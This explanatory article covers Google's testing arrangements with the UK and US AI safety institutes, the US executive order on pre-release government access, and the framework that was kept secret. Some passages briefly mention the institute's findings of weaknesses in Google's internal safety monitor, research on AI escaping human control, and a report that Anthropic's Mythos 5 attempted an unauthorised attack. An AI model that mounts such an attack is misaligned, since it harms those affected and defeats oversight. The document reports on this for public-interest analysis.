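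The December MoU contains safeguards for procurement. Taking part will neither help nor harm Google in any competition for government business, and the government intends to follow the law in future purchases. Neither side intends to do anything that could create an organisational conflict of interest in those purchases. The MoU has no equivalent clause on how the institute tests products, such as a rule that researchers who work with Google must stay out of evaluations of Gemini, or a right to publish findings over the company's objection.

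Close cooperation with AI companies makes a tester less independent, but it often lets the tester learn more. The monitor that the institute tested in 2026 was an internal Google system, which no outsider could have examined without the company's help. Narayan told Parliament in April 2026 that the institute works closely with companies to assess their safeguards and suggest improvements.

The institute's record gives some grounds for confidence. It published the weaknesses in Google's monitor seven months after the research MoU. It has also published unflattering findings about other partners' models, including an examination of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an unauthorised attack. It has not published a similar report on a named Gemini model, but the research partnership of December 2025 cannot have created that gap, because the institute had already published evaluations of OpenAI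 and Anthropic models by then.

Critics have not pointed to a case in which the institute softened, delayed or withheld a finding to please Google, but neither Google nor the government has shown what would prevent this.

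## How did Google's tie to the US institute develop?

Google's first formal tie to the US institute was through a research consortium, which it joined when the consortium launched in February 2024. NIST first announced an agreement to test Google's models in May 2026, about 20 months after announcing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Four weeks later, President Trump signed an executive order on government access to the most powerful models. Granting access is officially voluntary, but several policy analysts think companies can no longer safely refuse.

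### The consortium

Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium on 8 February 2024. It had more than 200 members, according to NIST, and would help develop guidelines for red-teaming, measuring what models can do, managing risk and watermarking synthetic content. NIST's list of inaugural members includes Google, along with Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

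Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with NIST. The current rules, in NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, let an organisation join if it can contribute "expertise, products, data, and/or models". Google can therefore qualify by sending staff, without supplying a model. The agreement must name every employee who takes part, even informally, and someone with authority to bind the company must sign it.

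None of these published terms lets the government demand access to a model. For example, a Google engineer could help design a test of dangerous chemical knowledge, and Google could then decline to let NIST run it on Gemini. NIST's approved description of the consortium includes the sentence "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium".

It is hard to find out what Google or any other member has contributed. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted in May 2026 that NIST had not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

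The Trump administration had by then changed the consortium's direction. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent members a revised CRADA, removing "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them and asking them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium, which would now focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, and promote the use of American AI.

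NIST also set up six task groups, and their subjects are closer to the old agenda than the new name suggests:

- draft standards for testing whether an AI system does what it is meant to do
- tools for assessing the risks and effects of AI
- gaps in the science of evaluation
- misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, studied with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services
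- templates for documenting models and data
- chemical and biological security, a group that NIST restarted from the original consortium

The templates could affect Google most visibly, because critics have complained about what it left out of its Gemini model cards. If the industry adopted a standard form with a space for outside testers, it would be easier to notice when a company left that space blank. Members may also do research on national security, but only in separate groups, and NIST alone decides who joins them, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*.

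In July 2026 NIST tightened its limits on what consortium members may say in public. The amended CRADA allows them one short approved statement about their participation. NIST told them not to say more and warned of "appropriate action" if they did. They may repost NIST's own announcements, but must send outside pieces such as op-eds to NIST for clearance. Outsiders therefore can't infer much from Google's silence about its work in the consortium, since Google may not be free to describe it.

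Google was still on the member list that NIST updated on 20 October 2026. It has probably signed the amendment, because NIST said in May that existing members "must sign" one. The formal notice, NIST (2026), said only that members "may be asked" to do so, but the length of the list suggests that signing was required. The list has about 190 names, although the consortium had brought together more than 280 organisations, and founding members such as Hugging Face, AMD and Bank of America are no longer on it. NIST may have removed members that did not sign, but it has not given that as the reason.

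### The agreements Google was not part of

The US institute signed its first announced testing agreements, memorandums with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. NIST planned to test the two companies' models and, in close collaboration with the UK institute, suggest safety improvements. Elizabeth Kelly, then the US institute's director, called the agreements "just the start". Neowin's *The U.S. AI Safety Institute will have early access to new models* described Google as "notably absent".

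Google could still have had an unannounced agreement with the institute, since Elon Musk's xAI had one. In March 2025 Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser to the Biden administration, mentioned on a podcast that the institute had a memorandum with xAI. They had signed it under Biden without announcing it, according to Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny*.

No comparable disclosure about Google has emerged, and it probably had no formal testing agreement with the US institute before 2026, though the evidence is indirect. Anthropic mentioned testing by both institutes when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, and OpenAI did the same for GPT-5. Google named only the UK institute when it launched Gemini 3. It also did not answer when Fortune asked whether either institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though a US test would have helped its case. But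 Google took months to confirm that the UK institute had tested that model, so its silence about the US institute is weak evidence.

### A new name and a narrower purpose

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". The institute would still make voluntary agreements with developers, but it would focus its evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

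The UK institute had moved towards security four months earlier, but it kept working on the danger that AI systems escape human control. Lutnick's examples did not include that danger, but he introduced them with "such as", so the list was not necessarily complete.

Lutnick also gave the US institute tasks that have more to do with competition. It would compare American models with those of adversaries, look for back doors and foreign influence in the adversaries' models, and track how widely other countries' systems were being adopted. It would also "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The body that might test Gemini for dangerous abilities therefore also had the job of protecting Google and its American rivals from such regulation. This gives the institute an interest in the success of the companies it examines, though it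 does not make its tests unreliable.

The institute would also be industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing commercial AI. A company like Google could expect to deal with one office instead of several agencies. A year later, the White House brought other agencies into the testing of frontier models.

### The agreement of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allow the US institute to evaluate models before their public release, continue testing them afterwards and do research with the companies.

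The testing can take place in classified settings, where testers can use secret knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks. This goes further than Lutnick's 2025 statement, which had put the institute in charge of "unclassified evaluations". Government staff from outside NIST may also help test the models Google hands over. They give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that the institute convenes from several agencies.

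NIST added that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, but it was describing developers in general and did not say that Google had agreed to do this for every model. Google had switched off only the safety filters for outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro, leaving the model's trained refusals in place.

The institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of models that were still unreleased. NIST did not list the models, so it is unclear whether they included any version of Gemini.

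NIST's announcement does not reproduce the agreements, and neither NIST nor Google appears to have published Google's. The public therefore does not know:

- whether Google must offer every major model or can choose
- how long before a launch the testing starts
- whether the institute can publish its findings
- how easily either side can leave

Because NIST calls the arrangements voluntary and describes no penalty, Google can presumably withdraw, but the terms could make that simple or awkward.

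NIST wrote in the announcement that the new agreements "build on previously announced partnerships", which the parties had "renegotiated" to match the administration's priorities. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* took this to mean that Google, Microsoft and xAI had renegotiated their own earlier agreements. But NIST had previously announced testing partnerships only with OpenAI and Anthropic, and xAI's first agreement had never been announced. NIST most likely meant that it had revised the two older agreements and then signed the three new ones on similar terms. If so, the sentence is not evidence that Google had an earlier agreement.

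Google has not publicly explained why it signed when it did, and the timing has led to speculation about its motives. The day before the announcement, the New York Times reported that the administration was considering an executive order on testing models before release. The companies must have been negotiating before that story appeared, though they may have already known about the possible order.

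### Can Google still refuse?

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directed several agencies to design a "voluntary framework" for early government access to any "covered frontier model". A developer that takes part can let officials use such a model for as long as 30 days ahead of its planned release to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government would choose these partners together. General release may come later, so the government could have a model for much longer than 30 days before the public does.

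A model is "covered" if its hacking ability passes a threshold that officials set through classified tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency lead the design of the framework. They must consult the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, but the order does not mention the US institute. The commerce secretary's role was a late addition, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. A rejected draft from May had left the secretary out and given the government 90 days with a model instead of 30.

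The institute may still do much of the practical work. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expected that assessments under the order might build on the institute's existing evaluations. The institute already has agreements with the main developers, experienced testers and a way to bring in experts from other agencies. Its agreements cover biological and chemical risks as well as hacking, but the order's threshold concerns only hacking. Google could therefore deal with the institute about one set of risks and with the NSA about whether the order covers a model.

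Formally, Google can decline to take part in the framework. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, and that the order did not invoke one. It argued that the courts would quickly stop officials who tried to require permits anyway.

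The doubts come from what the administration did next. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had asked it to limit the release. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

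Adam Conner tells this history in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. He argues that the export controls implicitly threatened every other developer, because a company that knows the government can take its product off the market will not treat a "request" as optional. Conner (2026) again described the result as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare.

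Conner is a critic of Trump, but a think tank on the right had already made a similar diagnosis. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the programme a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

In July, CNBC reported that the Trump administration had begun to decide which companies could use new frontier models early (republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official disputed this, saying the White House does not approve private companies' AI releases.

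The critics are more convincing about Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic lost the right to offer its models to the public, and OpenAI changed a launch it had already planned. Their case is less complete for Google, because none of Conner's examples involves it. Anthropic was also in a long dispute with the Defense Department, so its treatment may not show how officials would deal with a company on better terms with them. Conner also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate on security grounds.

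Even so, Google has a particular reason to take the precedent seriously, because the Commerce Department, which applied the export controls, also oversees the US institute. Lutnick said in a 2025 statement that the institute would collaborate with the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. There is no public evidence that an institute test led to the action against Anthropic. But a company that gives the institute an unreleased model is showing it to a department that can restrict the model, and the published description of Google's agreement mentions no limit on how officials may use the results.

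### A framework nobody outside can read

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House met its 1 August deadline for the framework but would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

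By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis. The group argues that frontier models should undergo rigorous testing, but that an administration with a record of retaliating against companies should not do it under secret rules (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government reached an agreement with the group in September, then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

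In refusing, the government had to list the records it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarised the list. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another 28 records, almost all of them emails to AI labs, name the trusted partners that the government had cleared to use a covered model before release. They date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners for more than a month before the framework was finished. The government cited national security and the confidentiality of the labs' customer lists, and it did not name the labs.

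Google has not said publicly whether it takes part in the framework, and it does not appear to have taken a position on whether the framework is really voluntary. Its restricted release of Gemini 4 Argon looks much like what the order describes. But Google attributed the restriction to its own safety concerns and unfinished tests, whereas OpenAI had said that the government asked it to limit GPT-5.6. Outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA classed Argon as a covered model, whether the US institute tested it, or whether officials helped choose who received it.

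The secrecy also affects the UK institute. Conner's open questions include whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Google promised the UK "priority technical access" to its frontier models in December 2025. If the framework does prevent sharing, Google may no longer be able to provide that access before release.
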